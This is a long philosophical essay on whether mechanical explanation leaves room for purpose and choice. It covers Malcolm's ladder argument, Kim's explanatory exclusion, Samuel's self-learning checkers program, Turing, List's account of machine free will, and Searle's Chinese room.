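Many people find this mysterious and ask what "she caused the movement" adds to "the movement occurred". Chisholm replied, fairly, that the same puzzle arises for events, since it is hard to say what "A caused B" adds to "A happened and then B happened". Agent causation also has an advantage over entelechy, because everybody agrees that people exist.

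But the theory has trouble explaining timing, as the philosopher C. D. Broad had pointed out in an earlier discussion of free will. The woman was in the room all morning, so her mere presence cannot explain why she got up at eleven. The obvious explanation is that she had become thirsty, but thirst has bodily causes, and the more it explains, the less the agent contributes. Chisholm could say that her thirst inclined her to get up without making her, but then nothing explains why she gave in to it at eleven and not at half past ten. He may be right that some things about action have no explanation. But his view then treats purposeful agency as basic and, like the modified version of entelechy, offers no rival explanation of purpose.

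### What the argument for mechanism still lacks

Step 5 of the central argument was that a source without purposes cannot explain purpose. Taken literally, this applies to mechanisms too, since molecules and switches have no purposes. Mechanists can reply that they appeal to the arrangement of the parts and show how it produces the behaviour, as the rule for the row of cells shows how the flag re-forms. Step 5 should therefore be limited to the claim that a purposeless source does not explain purpose until someone shows how purposeful behaviour comes from it.

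With that correction, the argument no longer proves that every explanation of purpose is mechanistic. A non-material factor that has no aims and follows known laws might also meet the requirement. Nobody has found such a factor, which supports Dennett's more cautious conclusion that only materialist theories have met the requirement so far.

Mechanistic explanations also postpone part of the question. A sea urchin's genes are highly organised, so anyone who uses them to explain the larva must also explain how they came to be organised that way. Natural selection explains this without assuming foresight. Ancestors whose embryos developed more reliably left more descendants, and variations that made development more reliable accumulated. The question therefore moves back to a simpler process, which biologists can study separately from the development of any one embryo.

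Driesch could not imagine a suitable machine and concluded that none could exist. That inference was a mistake, but it would also be a mistake to conclude from his failure that every purpose is mechanical. The marble in its bowl recovers from a disturbance without having a goal, so it is debatable whether a divided embryo is pursuing one. Even a complete account of the embryo's signals and genes would not explain the woman's thirst or her thought of the water in the kitchen.

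## A man climbing a ladder: whether a complete mechanical account leaves room for purpose

Neuroscientists might one day explain the woman's thirst and her thought of the water mechanistically too. Some philosophers fear that such an explanation would abolish her purpose. Norman Malcolm's *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968) gives the example of a man who climbs a ladder to get his hat back after it has blown onto a roof. If the activity of his nerve cells fully explains how his arms and legs moved, his wish for the hat seems to have had no part in it.

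### Malcolm's argument

By "mechanism" Malcolm meant the view that a neurophysiological theory could explain and predict every movement of the human body, except those that outside forces cause. If someone says "Get up!" and the man gets up, the theory explains his movements by the effect of the sound waves on his ears and nerves. It gives sufficient causes, which guarantee that the movement follows, and it never mentions desires, intentions or purposes. No such theory existed, but Malcolm asked what would follow if one were true. His argument runs roughly like this:

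1. The man's neural states are sufficient to cause his movements up the ladder.
2. This complete explanation competes with the explanation by his wish. Since the neural states are sufficient, he would have moved in the same way without wanting his hat.
3. A wish causes a movement only if the movement would not have happened without the wish.
4. So he did not climb because he wanted his hat.
5. The same reasoning applies to all human behaviour, so nobody ever acts for a purpose.

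The argument depends mainly on step 2. Step 1 just applies mechanism to the climb, although people who regard agents as basic causes, as Chisholm did, would reject it. Step 3 is plausible as long as no second cause would otherwise have produced the same movement.

Malcolm considered a milder conclusion, that people have wishes and intentions that never affect what they do. He rejected it because he thought a state with no effect on behaviour would not be an intention. He concluded that if mechanism is true, people have no intentions, desires or beliefs.

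He also compared the neural case with a man who turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric motor opens the door. The man didn't open the door, because nothing he did had any influence on it. If a second motor turned the knob, he didn't turn the knob either. He could still say that he moved his hand, but the neurophysiological theory explains that movement too, without reference to his intention. The comparison is misleading, because the motors would have turned the knob and opened the door even if the man had kept his hands in his pockets, whereas the events in his nerves are part of how people ordinarily move their hands.

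### Why Malcolm thought a wish unlike a law of nature

If explanations by wishes rested on explanations by nerve cells, the two could not compete. Malcolm thought this dependence was impossible because the two rely on different kinds of general statement. A neural law has the form "Whenever an organism of structure S is in state q, it makes movement m." A purposive principle has the form "Whenever someone has a goal and believes that an action is required for it, they do it." Both hold only if nothing interferes. A broken arm might prevent the movement that the neural law predicts. In the purposive case, the man with the hat might be afraid of ladders, or suspect that someone will take the ladder away while he is on the roof.

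With this proviso, Malcolm argued, the purposive principle is true by the meaning of its words. If the man knew that there was a ladder, had nothing against climbing it and still stayed on the ground, he did not really want his hat back. No experiment could refute the principle. The neural law is different, because it is always conceivable that the neural state occurs, nothing interferes and the arm still doesn't move.

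Malcolm inferred that neural laws could not be more basic than purposive principles. If going without food makes people hungry only because it starves their cells, the first regularity depends on the second and would fail without it. A truth of meaning can't fail, so it can't depend on a law of nature in this way. *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes* (Sayre-McCord, 1989) describes two stronger conclusions that philosophers have drawn from the conceptual link: that reasons don't cause actions, and that explaining action is fundamentally different from explaining nature. Malcolm did not deny that reasons can be causes. He thought it natural to say that wanting the hat caused the man to climb, provided that mechanism is false.

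The inference fails in a simpler case. A fatal dose of poison kills whoever takes it if nothing interferes. This is true by definition, so no discovery in chemistry could refute it. But chemistry can explain why a gram of a certain substance is a fatal dose and how it killed a particular victim. Similarly, it may be true by definition that people who want something tend to act accordingly, while neuroscience explains what in this man served as his desire for his hat and how it moved his legs.

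### Whether anyone can assert mechanism

Malcolm then applied his argument to people who believe in mechanism. He argued that intentional activities require purposes, because they have parts that people do for the sake of the whole. Someone painting a wall, for example, dips the brush in order to paint. To assert something is to utter a sentence intentionally. So if mechanism rules out purposes, it also rules out assertions, and anyone who asserts that mechanism is true provides a counterexample to it.

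A man can't sensibly say that he is unconscious, but someone else can say it about him. No one, however, can consistently assert that mechanism is true of everybody. Nor could anyone have reasons for asserting it, since saying something for a reason is also intentional. Malcolm proposed a motto for mechanists: "One cannot speak, therefore one must be silent."

He did not think this proved mechanism false. He thought the universe might have contained only creatures whose every movement had a neurophysiological explanation, and none of them would have meant anything by the noises they made. The paradox gives no independent support to step 2, because it relies on that step. If a movement can have both a neural cause and a purpose, so can the movements of a speaker's lips, and people can assert mechanism without contradicting themselves. And since people plainly do assert things, any good evidence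 for mechanism is also evidence that neural causes and purposes are compatible.

In a postscript, Malcolm admitted that he had not really proved that one sequence of movements cannot have both a mechanical and a purposive explanation, and he hoped the paper would provoke a convincing defence of the view that it can.

### Goldman's reply

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim reopened the dispute in *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1993), first published in 1989. He recounts that Alvin Goldman replied to Malcolm immediately. Goldman accepted that, except in cases with more than one sufficient cause, a wish can cause a climb only if the climb would not have happened without the wish. But he denied that a sufficient neural cause makes the wish unnecessary.

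Goldman imagined that laws of nature connect the man's wish with his neural state, so that neither occurs without the other. Without the wish, the man would then have been in a different neural state and might well have stayed on the ground. Step 2 removes the wish but leaves every nerve cell as it was, which would be impossible under these laws. Similarly, the equal sides of a triangular peg are sufficient for it to fit its hole in three positions, but it doesn't follow that the peg would still fit in all three if its angles were unequal, because a triangle with equal sides can't have unequal angles.

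This is enough to block Malcolm's inference, but it doesn't establish that the wish causes anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives the example of a knife and its shadow. If the shadow had been absent, the wound would have been too, but the shadow did not cut anyone. A wish that merely accompanies a neural state might likewise cause nothing.

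Malcolm made a related objection to the view that wishes and intentions are by-products of the brain. On that view, he said, the neural state that makes people climb might always produce an intention *not* to climb, which is absurd. So laws that pair intentions with neural states aren't enough. There must also be some reason to count the neural state as the intention, and what the state does could be that reason.

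### A wish that consists in a neural state

Many philosophers now say that the neural state realises the intention. On one version of this view, an intention is whatever state has certain causes and effects. The intention to fetch the hat arises from seeing it on the roof and wanting it back, and it leads to a search for a ladder. In this man, the state with those causes and effects is a particular pattern of nerve activity, but it could be a different pattern in someone else, much as hunger for fish has different physical bases in people and sharks.

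Suppose a committee of five passes a motion because Ann, Ben and Carol raise their hands. It also passes because a majority supports it. These explanations don't compete, because the majority consists in those three votes. The three votes were sufficient, but it doesn't follow that the motion would have passed without a majority. Step 2 relies on the same faulty inference if the man's wish consists in his neural state.

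Malcolm rejected the simpler view that an intention is identical with a brain process. He thought it was meaningless to try to discover whether an intention is located in the brain. But an intention could consist in brain activity without having a separate location to discover, just as a committee's majority has no location in the room apart from that of its members.

The voting example also suggests why the wish might explain the climb better than the neural state. If Dan had voted for the motion and Ben against it, the motion would still have passed. Similarly, the man would still have climbed if a few of his nerve cells had fired differently, as long as he still wanted his hat. The philosophers Christian List and Peter Menzies argue on such grounds that the mental state can be what makes the difference to behaviour. Critics object that the particular neural event then no longer counts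 as the cause, which is awkward for anyone who thinks all movements have physical causes.

### Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion

Kim thought Malcolm had seen a real problem. According to Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion, an event cannot have more than one complete and independent explanation. He therefore asked whether the explanation in terms of the man's wish is independent of the one in terms of his nerve cells.

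Kim found Goldman's position unstable. If the wish and the neural state are each sufficient for the climb, the climb has two sufficient causes, like a house fire that starts when lightning strikes just as someone drops a lit match. That can happen, but it would be very odd if every human action were like this. If the wish and the neural state are instead two parts of a single cause, neither explanation is complete. It is also hard to believe that a wish acts on the muscles directly. If it moves them at all, it must do so through the nerves.

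Kim concluded that the climb can have both explanations, but that at least one must depend on the other or be incomplete. This leaves room for the man's purpose. If his wish consists in a neural state, the explanation that cites the wish depends on the neural explanation, just as the majority depends on the votes.

Moore (2016), in *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation*, reports that by 2005 Kim had come to regard talk of dependent mental causes as a "gimmick". If the neural state is sufficient to cause the climb, a separate wish does not help cause it, even if the wish depends on that state. Kim's solution was to treat the wish as the neural event itself, so that the wish causes the climb because the neural event does.

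Moore extends the stricter view to explanations. Someone with a complete physical explanation of sleep, for example, would not need to mention tiredness, and Moore thinks this threatens mental explanations if mental events are just physical ones. But an unnecessary explanation can still be true. People who knew everything about the man's brain might not need to say that he wanted his hat, but he would still have wanted it, whereas Malcolm concluded that he had no such wish.

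Other philosophers reject Kim's principle or want to weaken it. McIntyre (2002), in *Supervenience and Explanatory Exclusion*, objects that people value explanations at several levels because they can describe the same events in several ways. Anyone who accepts only the most basic level may lose sight of what they wanted to explain. A list of muscle contractions, for instance, leaves out the roof and the hat. Gibb, in *Explanatory Exclusion and Causal Exclusion*, argues that Kim's principle assumes an implausible account of what makes two explanations distinct, though a far weaker principle could replace it. *Mechanism and purpose* goes further, defending purposive and mechanistic explanations as both complete and autonomous because replacing either with the other loses something. But that loss does not make them independent. People also learn something from hearing that a majority supported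 a proposal that they wouldn't learn from a list of names, but whether there was a majority still depends on how the people on the list voted.

Kim's challenge remains serious for anyone who holds that a wish is separate from all the events in the brain and that those events are sufficient for every movement. But mechanists don't have to hold both views. They can say that the wish is a neural event or consists in one, in which case a complete neural account of the climb includes the wish, even if the word "wish" never appears in it.

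### The same argument about a machine

People often use Malcolm's argument against machines without applying it to themselves. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Malcolm's Argument* spells out the machine version. Everything a machine does can be explained by its workings, like the neural explanation of human behaviour. Behaviour with such an explanation cannot be autonomous, so machines cannot act autonomously.

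The second premise is no better for machines than for people. If a complete neural account of the man's climbing is compatible with his having a purpose, a complete account of a robot's circuits does not by itself show that the robot has none. Critics can still point to some other difference between the robot and the man, but they then need to argue that purpose depends on it.

According to Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, such arguments generally claim that an agent must have a certain property and that no machine can have it. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker proposed the ability to think of oneself as "I", since she took an intention to involve a thought such as "I shall do this". Berkich replies that this requirement is too strict even for people, since a caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping a sabre-toothed tiger would lose valuable seconds. Whether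 or not this reply succeeds, Baker's argument is a better kind of objection than pointing to a circuit diagram, because it identifies something that a purposeful agent is supposed to need.

The comparison with people only removes the objection that a complete mechanical explanation rules out purpose. An electric kettle has a complete mechanical explanation too, and that is no reason to think it wants to switch itself off. An argument that something has a purpose has to depend on what its mechanism is like.

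Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* discusses a thermostat that "does what it can" to keep a room near 68 degrees. Its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and this one simple mechanism covers everything the thermostat supposedly does for the sake of its goal, so mentioning the goal adds nothing. The man with the hat, by contrast, might use a ladder, borrow a long pole or ask a neighbour for help, and no single mechanism as simple as a switch covers all of these.

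A mechanical account can also help to identify a purpose. Suppose the man also meant to inspect his gutters. He then had two reasons to climb, but he may have acted on only one. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the reason someone acts on is the one that causes the action. Tracing the causes in the man's brain might therefore reveal whether he climbed for the hat or for the gutters.

Davidson added that the reason must cause the action in the right way. In a case Berkich adapts from Davidson, Smith wants to fly to London, England, and boards a plane marked "London" that is going to London, Ontario. A hijacker secretly diverts it to England. Smith's wish caused him to board, and he got where he wanted to go, but only by accident.

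The same distinction matters for one of Malcolm's own examples, in which a boy runs after a ball and a technician can make him move the same way by controlling his nervous system. Malcolm feared that such demonstrations would make people stop seeing purposes in one another. But a complete account would show that if the ball bounces off a wall, a boy chasing it turns because he sees it bounce, whereas a boy under the technician's control turns only if the technician makes him.

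Engineers could look for similar differences in machines. If they could fully explain how two household robots work, they might find that one contains only a fixed list of motor commands, which happened to suit the kitchen that day. The other might have inner states that play part of the role of belief and desire, like those of the torpedo equipped to search for an absent ship.

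## A checkers program: following rules and choosing

A checkers program has to select one move over others, because the rules of the game usually allow several, whereas a robot that runs through a fixed list of motor commands never has to select. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved with practice until it could beat him, and he described it in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). The next year he and Norbert Wiener, who had helped write the 1943 paper on the torpedo, disagreed in the journal *Science* about whether such a machine can produce anything its programmer did not put in. Because Samuel knew the program's rules in detail, the program is a good case for asking whether a machine that follows rules can also choose.

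### How the program selected a move

No computer could follow every line of play to the end. Samuel estimated that this would take 10²¹ centuries even at three moves per billionth of a second. His program looked only a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and further where a capture was coming. It scored each position it reached with a weighted sum of features, such as how many more pieces it had than its opponent.

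The opponent would not help the machine reach the highest-scoring position, so the program worked backwards. It assumed that the opponent would make the reply that left the machine with the lowest score, and it selected the move whose worst outcome was best. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

Suppose the machine can make move A or move B, the opponent has two replies to each, and the program looks no further. Each extra piece is worth 10 points. The other feature is mobility, which is how many more moves the machine has available than its opponent. The last two columns show the scores with mobility weighted at 1 and at 4.

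| Machine's move | Opponent's reply | Extra pieces | Mobility | Score, weight 1 | Score, weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 1 | −3 | 7 | −2 |
| A | Second | 1 | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| B | First | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| B | Second | 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

With a weight of 1, the worst outcome is 7 after A and 2 after B, so the program plays A. B could lead to the highest score, 20, but a sensible opponent would not allow it. With a weight of 4, the worst outcome is −2 after A and 8 after B, so the program plays B, giving up the extra piece for freedom of movement. The program's choice changes from A to B at a weight of 2.

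The program adjusted such weights itself. Suppose it plays A, the opponent makes the first reply, and the program records a score of 7 for the new position. One turn later its look-ahead gives −5, because it is about to lose some of its cramped pieces. The drop suggests that 7 was too high and that poor mobility should have counted for more. The program tracked how well each feature agreed with such changes and set the weights accordingly. Like the torpedo's steering, this method corrects errors, and it could go wrong in a similar way. An oversight in an early version caused oscillations, which Samuel compared to the effect of long delays in a feedback loop.

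The program also changed which features it used in its score. It used 16 at a time, with 22 more in reserve, and kept replacing the least useful ones. It practised by playing against itself as two players, Alpha, which changed its weights during a game, and Beta, which did not. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it unstuck. After a first series of 28 games, people described the program as a better-than-average player, although it still could not use two kings to beat one in a corner of the board.

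### Whether anything comes out that nobody put in

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used checkers programs to argue against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. He wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play the programs could beat their programmer with tactics that might be unforeseen, so their maker did not have completely effective control over them. He worried mainly about machines with more serious tasks, which might act so fast that people would understand them only when it was too late to intervene. A machine that learned to fight by playing a war game might also win on points at the cost of national survival, if the rules of the game did not match what the machine's owners wanted.

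Samuel replied that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will, according to Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He said that, apart from the occasional malfunction, a machine puts out only what someone has put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Anyone who disagrees, he argued, must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and "man's actions are as mechanical as the machine's".

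Samuel and Wiener disagreed more about what counts as putting something into the program than about what the program did. Samuel put in the procedure for adjusting the weights, but the weights also depended on the games. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener later accepted that "in one sense" the designer had built in the machine's unexpected intelligence. But he pointed out that if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, he should have beaten it easily, whereas for a while it beat him rather consistently. Wiener added that such a machine picks up part of its playing style from its opponents.

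A program can also differ from what its programmer intended. During Samuel's second series of tests, a programming error stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights. The computer followed its instructions correctly, but they were not what Samuel intended. Wiener gave the example of a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible, which bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles nobody will buy. The owner's intention explains how the factory came to behave this way, but the owner never wanted the result.

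### Lovelace's objection

Samuel's claim was more than a century old. In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed, "has no pretensions to originate anything". It could do only what people knew how to order it to do. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) answers several versions of this objection. In response to the claim that machines never do anything really new, Turing asked who can be certain that their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught. He also disputed the claim that machines never surprise us. They often surprised him, he wrote, largely because he calculated too hastily what they would do. He thought people overlook such surprises because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

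But surprise is weak evidence of choice, since the answer to a long multiplication can surprise the person who works it out. Turing's better reply was that the teacher of a learning machine will often know very little about what happens inside it. This fits badly with the idea that the machine does only what people know how to order. Samuel knew how to order his program to learn, but he could not have dictated moves better than his own. He could not even define some of the concepts that checkers experts seemed to use.

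An article in The American Scholar defends Lovelace's view, arguing that a computer cannot think but preserves people's thoughts in a form it can execute. That describes the minimax procedure well, but not the weights the program arrived at, because nobody had thought of those beforehand.

### The option Samuel left out

The second half of Samuel's dilemma combines the claim that people's actions are mechanical with the claim that their will is an illusion. He did not mention a third option, that people's actions are mechanical and their will is real, as may be true of the man who climbed the ladder for his hat.

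This is close to compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything they do. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) cites a survey in which almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. Compatibilism may be wrong, but Samuel needed an argument against it. He also needed an account of a human will that is neither mechanical nor illusory, and any such account faces the postponement objection.

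The third option does not show that the checkers program has a will, but Wiener's warnings did not depend on machines having one, because the war machine would do its damage by following the rules of its game. In a 1952 paper, he wrote that the danger came from machines that embody human stupidity, not from any independent will of theirs. Samuel (1981) quoted this and thought it was still true of the much more complex computers of his day.

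### Rules that describe and rules that something consults

"It only follows rules" can mean two things, because the rules can be what Turing called "rules of conduct" or what he called "laws of behaviour". A rule of conduct is a precept that someone can be aware of and act on, such as stopping at a red light. A law of behaviour is a law of nature as it applies to a body, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. The man squeaks without consulting this law, just as a planet stays in orbit without consulting the law of gravity.

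Turing used the distinction against an argument that people cannot be machines. On this argument, anyone who lived by a definite set of rules of conduct would be no better than a machine, but people have no such set, because no list of precepts covers every situation. Turing agreed that there is no such list. But the conclusion does not follow, because something could be a machine without having rules of conduct. The argument would work better with laws of behaviour, since a body completely governed by such laws would be a sort of machine, but its defenders would then have to show that no such laws govern people.

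Samuel's program follows rules in both senses. The currents in the computer obey the laws of physics without consulting them. The computer also stores the weights in its memory and reads them each time it scores a position, so it consults them, which a planet never does, whether or not it understands them. A woman walking round a chair may be different. Laws might cover everything her nerve cells do, although she consults no instructions. Some machines may resemble her. Samuel mentioned another approach to learning, in which rewards and punishments train a randomly connected network of switches. Such a network might play checkers without storing any instructions about the game.

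The objection that a machine only follows rules also applies to people if "rules" means laws of behaviour and mechanism is true of people. If "rules" means precepts, the objection fits Samuel's program better than it fits people. But someone can consult a precept and still choose, as when a cook reads a recipe and decides to leave out the salt. Critics who say that the program merely follows rules must therefore think it lacks something else, and they have suggested several things this might be.

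### Unpredictability and chance

Unpredictability is a poor test of whether something chooses, though some people think that a real choice must be unpredictable. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer a number they had not tried, but nothing suggests that it chose its answers. People who do choose are often easy to predict. List always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants. The order is up to him, and his friends can predict it because they know his reason.

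Others think that choice requires chance. MacKay proposed testing whether an artefact is deterministic by giving two identical copies the same information and seeing whether they always act the same way. Two copies of Samuel's program would, as long as they had played the same games. MacKay observed that people commonly suppose human beings would not. But nobody can run the test on people, because no two have identical brains and histories. If choice did require chance, and brains turned out to be deterministic, nobody would ever have chosen anything.

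Chance is also easy to add to a machine. Turing described computers with an instruction to throw a die, or do something equivalent, and noted that some people said these had free will, though he would not use the phrase himself. An observer usually cannot tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine without one could get a similar effect from the digits of π. If Samuel's program threw a die to decide between moves A and B, it could play either one in the same circumstances. But the difference between their scores would no longer affect its move, so it would have less control over what it did.

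Chance is more useful for finding options than for deciding between them. Turing gave the example of looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Trying numbers at random will eventually turn up 81, but something other than chance has to check that 81 is right.

### Changing one's rules

Samuel's program changed its weights but not its procedure for changing them. Turing thought some readers would find the idea of a learning machine paradoxical, because if a machine's rules completely describe how it will react, whatever happens to it, they shouldn't be able to change. He answered that learning changes only less fundamental rules, which hold for a time. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws can change while it stays in force.

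People can change more than the program could. It could adjust a weighted sum but not consider whether a weighted sum was the best method. Samuel could, and in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* he introduced a different technique that he thought much better. But his brain presumably worked by the same basic laws before and after he changed his mind. A definition of choosing that requires the power to change every rule governing one's behaviour would therefore exclude people too, while one that requires changing only some of those rules would include Samuel's program.

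One could set the requirement somewhere in between, but then people and the program differ only in degree. Wiener saw it this way. He thought human players almost certainly have a wider choice of policies than the program, but that their intelligence and imagination limit them too.

### Choosing one's ends

Samuel decided what the program would play for. He did not let it change the term that rewarded extra pieces, which he called one of the instructions that define its task. If he had reversed the sign of that term, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces, and learning would only have made it better at losing them.

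The fixed term, which made the program count pieces, also kept it from learning a useless way to score positions. The program learned by bringing its earlier scores into line with its later ones, and without the fixed term it could have done this perfectly by giving every position the same score. Samuel pointed out that it might, for example, just count the squares on the board. The program could improve its play, but it could not choose what counted as an improvement.

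But people do not choose all their ends either. The woman at her desk never decided that thirst should bother her. To choose between two ends, she needs some basis for preferring one, such as a further end. Either she did not choose that further end, or she chose it on another basis, and the same question arises. So nobody could meet a requirement to choose all their ends.

She does meet a more modest requirement that the program fails, which is to have many ends and be able to give one up for another. She might put off her drink to finish a paragraph, or abandon a game of checkers because a pan has caught fire. The program can give up a piece for mobility, but it has no other end for which it could give up winning. This limitation comes from what Samuel included in the program, and a machine with several competing ends would not have it.

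Someone can also choose how to pursue a goal that another person set, as a lawyer does when deciding how to argue a client's case. The program might therefore choose its moves even though the goal of winning was Samuel's. Samuel wrote that goal into the program by hand, whereas training can give a machine goals that nobody intended.

### Responding to reasons

A better mark of choice is that the reasons for and against an action affect whether one does it. People can meet this test, although tiredness or prejudice can make them miss good reasons. The test also helps explain why courts treat a planned crime differently from harm done by a sleepwalker, who might have done the same thing whatever the reasons against it.

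Samuel's program meets this condition within very narrow limits. With a mobility weight of 4, it plays B because A could leave its pieces cramped. If the first reply to A left the two sides equally mobile, A would guarantee 10 points and B only 8, so the program would play A. It also reduces the weight of a feature that stops being a good guide to later scores, whereas a thermostat cannot change how much weight it gives the temperature. But the program would not go easy on a nervous child or stop for a fire alarm, because it has no information about either.

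One can object that the program responds only to numbers. A human player may understand that cramped pieces are a reason to avoid A because they are easy to trap. The program stores a number that tends to go with bad results, but no explanation of why. However, human players also act on hunches they cannot explain, so requiring them to be able to explain a reason is too strict. Still, responding to a reason must differ somehow from merely being affected by something, or a thermostat would respond to reasons too.

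### Choice at the level of agency

List offers a way to draw this line. He says that a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It has more than one course of action open to it.
- Those states make the difference to what it does.

None of these requires unpredictability or consciousness. List does not try to settle whether any current AI system has free will, but he thinks the idea is less far-fetched than people expect.

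The second condition looks impossible for a deterministic system, which can do only one thing next. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose a woman has the same beliefs and desires on Monday and Tuesday, but her brain differs in minute details, and she has tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday. On each day the complete state of her brain allowed only one drink, but her state as an agent, described by her beliefs and desires, allowed either. List argues that the agent level matters for choice because our best explanations of what people do are at that level. Economists and political scientists, for example, explain behaviour by assuming that people have options.

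Perhaps the other drink seems possible only because the description leaves out what settled the matter. The result of a roulette spin is also open if the description leaves out the ball's exact speed, yet the wheel chooses nothing. List can answer that the wheel has no beliefs or desires and so fails his other conditions. That is a good answer about the wheel, but it will not satisfy people who think a free choice requires that the woman could have had coffee on Monday with her brain exactly as it was. List in effect denies this requirement because explanations of human action work well without it, but he does not show that it is incoherent.

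List does not think that a simple chess computer has free will. One can describe it as choosing the best move, but he thinks one can explain its behaviour just as well, and in some ways more simply, by describing it as a device with a rule that assigns a next position to each position on the board. However, the rule is short only if one states it in terms of the scores, and List concedes in a footnote that this may not really eliminate the idea of choosing. A table of the next position for every possible board would be far too long to write out. In Samuel's program the rule also changes as the program learns, but Samuel could explain the changes in a few pages without mentioning beliefs, so the program would probably fail List's test as well.

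List adds that if an AI system is so complex that explaining it without goals and beliefs is infeasible in practice, one could say that it chooses, as he says people do. But whether an explanation is feasible depends partly on the skill of the people looking for one, and the system would not lose its ability to choose if they found a better method. List can accept this, because he treats the need to explain a system by its goals and beliefs as evidence that it is an agent, not as what makes it one. That evidence is weak, though, when the need arises only because people don't know how the system works.

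His first condition raises another difficulty, because beliefs have to be about something. Samuel stored a board position as rows of ones and zeros, and a 1 in a certain place meant a piece on a certain square "by convention", one that Samuel himself had set. If that convention is the only reason the program's inner states are about checkers, it is doubtful that they are the program's own beliefs.

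## A vending machine and a frog: what makes an inner state about a goal

Samuel's rows of ones and zeros could have recorded the weather under a different convention. Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that the same is true of every symbol in every computer, and that running a program is never enough to make a machine's inner states about anything. If he is right, a goal stored in a robot's memory is a goal only to the people who interpret it as one.

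### The man in the room

Searle was responding to programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that he did not eat it, without reading this in the story, because its programmers had supplied information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers said the program literally understood the story.

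Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him batches of Chinese writing, with English instructions for matching the symbols by shape and passing other symbols back. Unknown to him, they call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the symbols he passes back "answers". Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything the computer does, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding, and that any meaning the symbols seem to have is in the minds of the people who write the program or interpret its output.

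The argument also applies to purpose. Suppose the instructions tell him to keep passing out symbols until a particular symbol comes in, and the people outside send that symbol only when there is a glass of water on the desk. He works until it arrives, but he isn't trying to get anyone a drink, because he doesn't know the symbol has anything to do with water. The household robot's stored goal would be like that symbol. Searle thought people say an automatic door "knows" when to open because tools extend their users' purposes.

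According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's target was functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever material plays that role. Functionalists can reply that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work entirely in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word. That is true of the man, but it doesn't follow that nothing inside him understands Chinese. Most people don't know, for example, that their brains work out distances from small differences between the images in their two eyes. Still, Searle could fairly ask for some reason to believe in this second understander besides the correct answers.

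Another reply is to put the computer inside a robot, with a camera to see with and limbs to act with. Searle imagined the man inside the robot instead. Some of the symbols come from the camera and others move the limbs, but the man doesn't know this and understands no more than before. Searle added that anyone who makes this reply concedes his main point, since they rely on causal connections with the outside world and not on symbols alone.

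His answer is less convincing here. The man has taken the place of the robot's processor, and one component need not know what the whole is doing, just as the nerve cells in the woman's brain don't know that she is thirsty. But the robot reply is incomplete, because a causal connection is not enough to make a state about something. An automatic door is causally connected to the people who walk up to it, but it has no state that is about them. Anyone who accepts the reply still has to say which connections are enough.

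Searle thought that aboutness comes from the causal powers of the brain. He regarded brains as machines, so he accepted that machines can think, and he allowed that a man-made machine could think if it duplicated those powers. Martians might think with a different chemistry, just as something without chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. But he thought that copying only the pattern in which nerve cells fire would not be enough, because someone could copy that pattern with water pipes and valves. However, he did not identify which powers matter, and nobody can test for aboutness the way chemists test for photosynthesis, by looking for its products.

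### A coin detector moves to Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, used a much simpler device, an American vending machine whose mechanism enters a state he calls Q when someone inserts a quarter. Some worthless metal slugs also trigger Q. People then say that the machine has made a mistake, but slugs trigger Q by the same physical laws as quarters do. The mechanism is a quarter detector, rather than a quarter-or-slug detector, only because its builders and owners want quarters.

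Suppose the machine is moved to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 were made from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines could not distinguish them. The machine still accepts the same coins, but different acceptances now count as errors.

| Object accepted | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Correct | Error |
| Quarter-balboa | Error | Correct |
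| Slug | Error | Error |

This result also depends on how the machine is chosen or used. Dennett says that if the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder chose the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, the first quarter-balboa it accepts there is a correct detection. If the machine arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will mean something once someone puts the machine to use.

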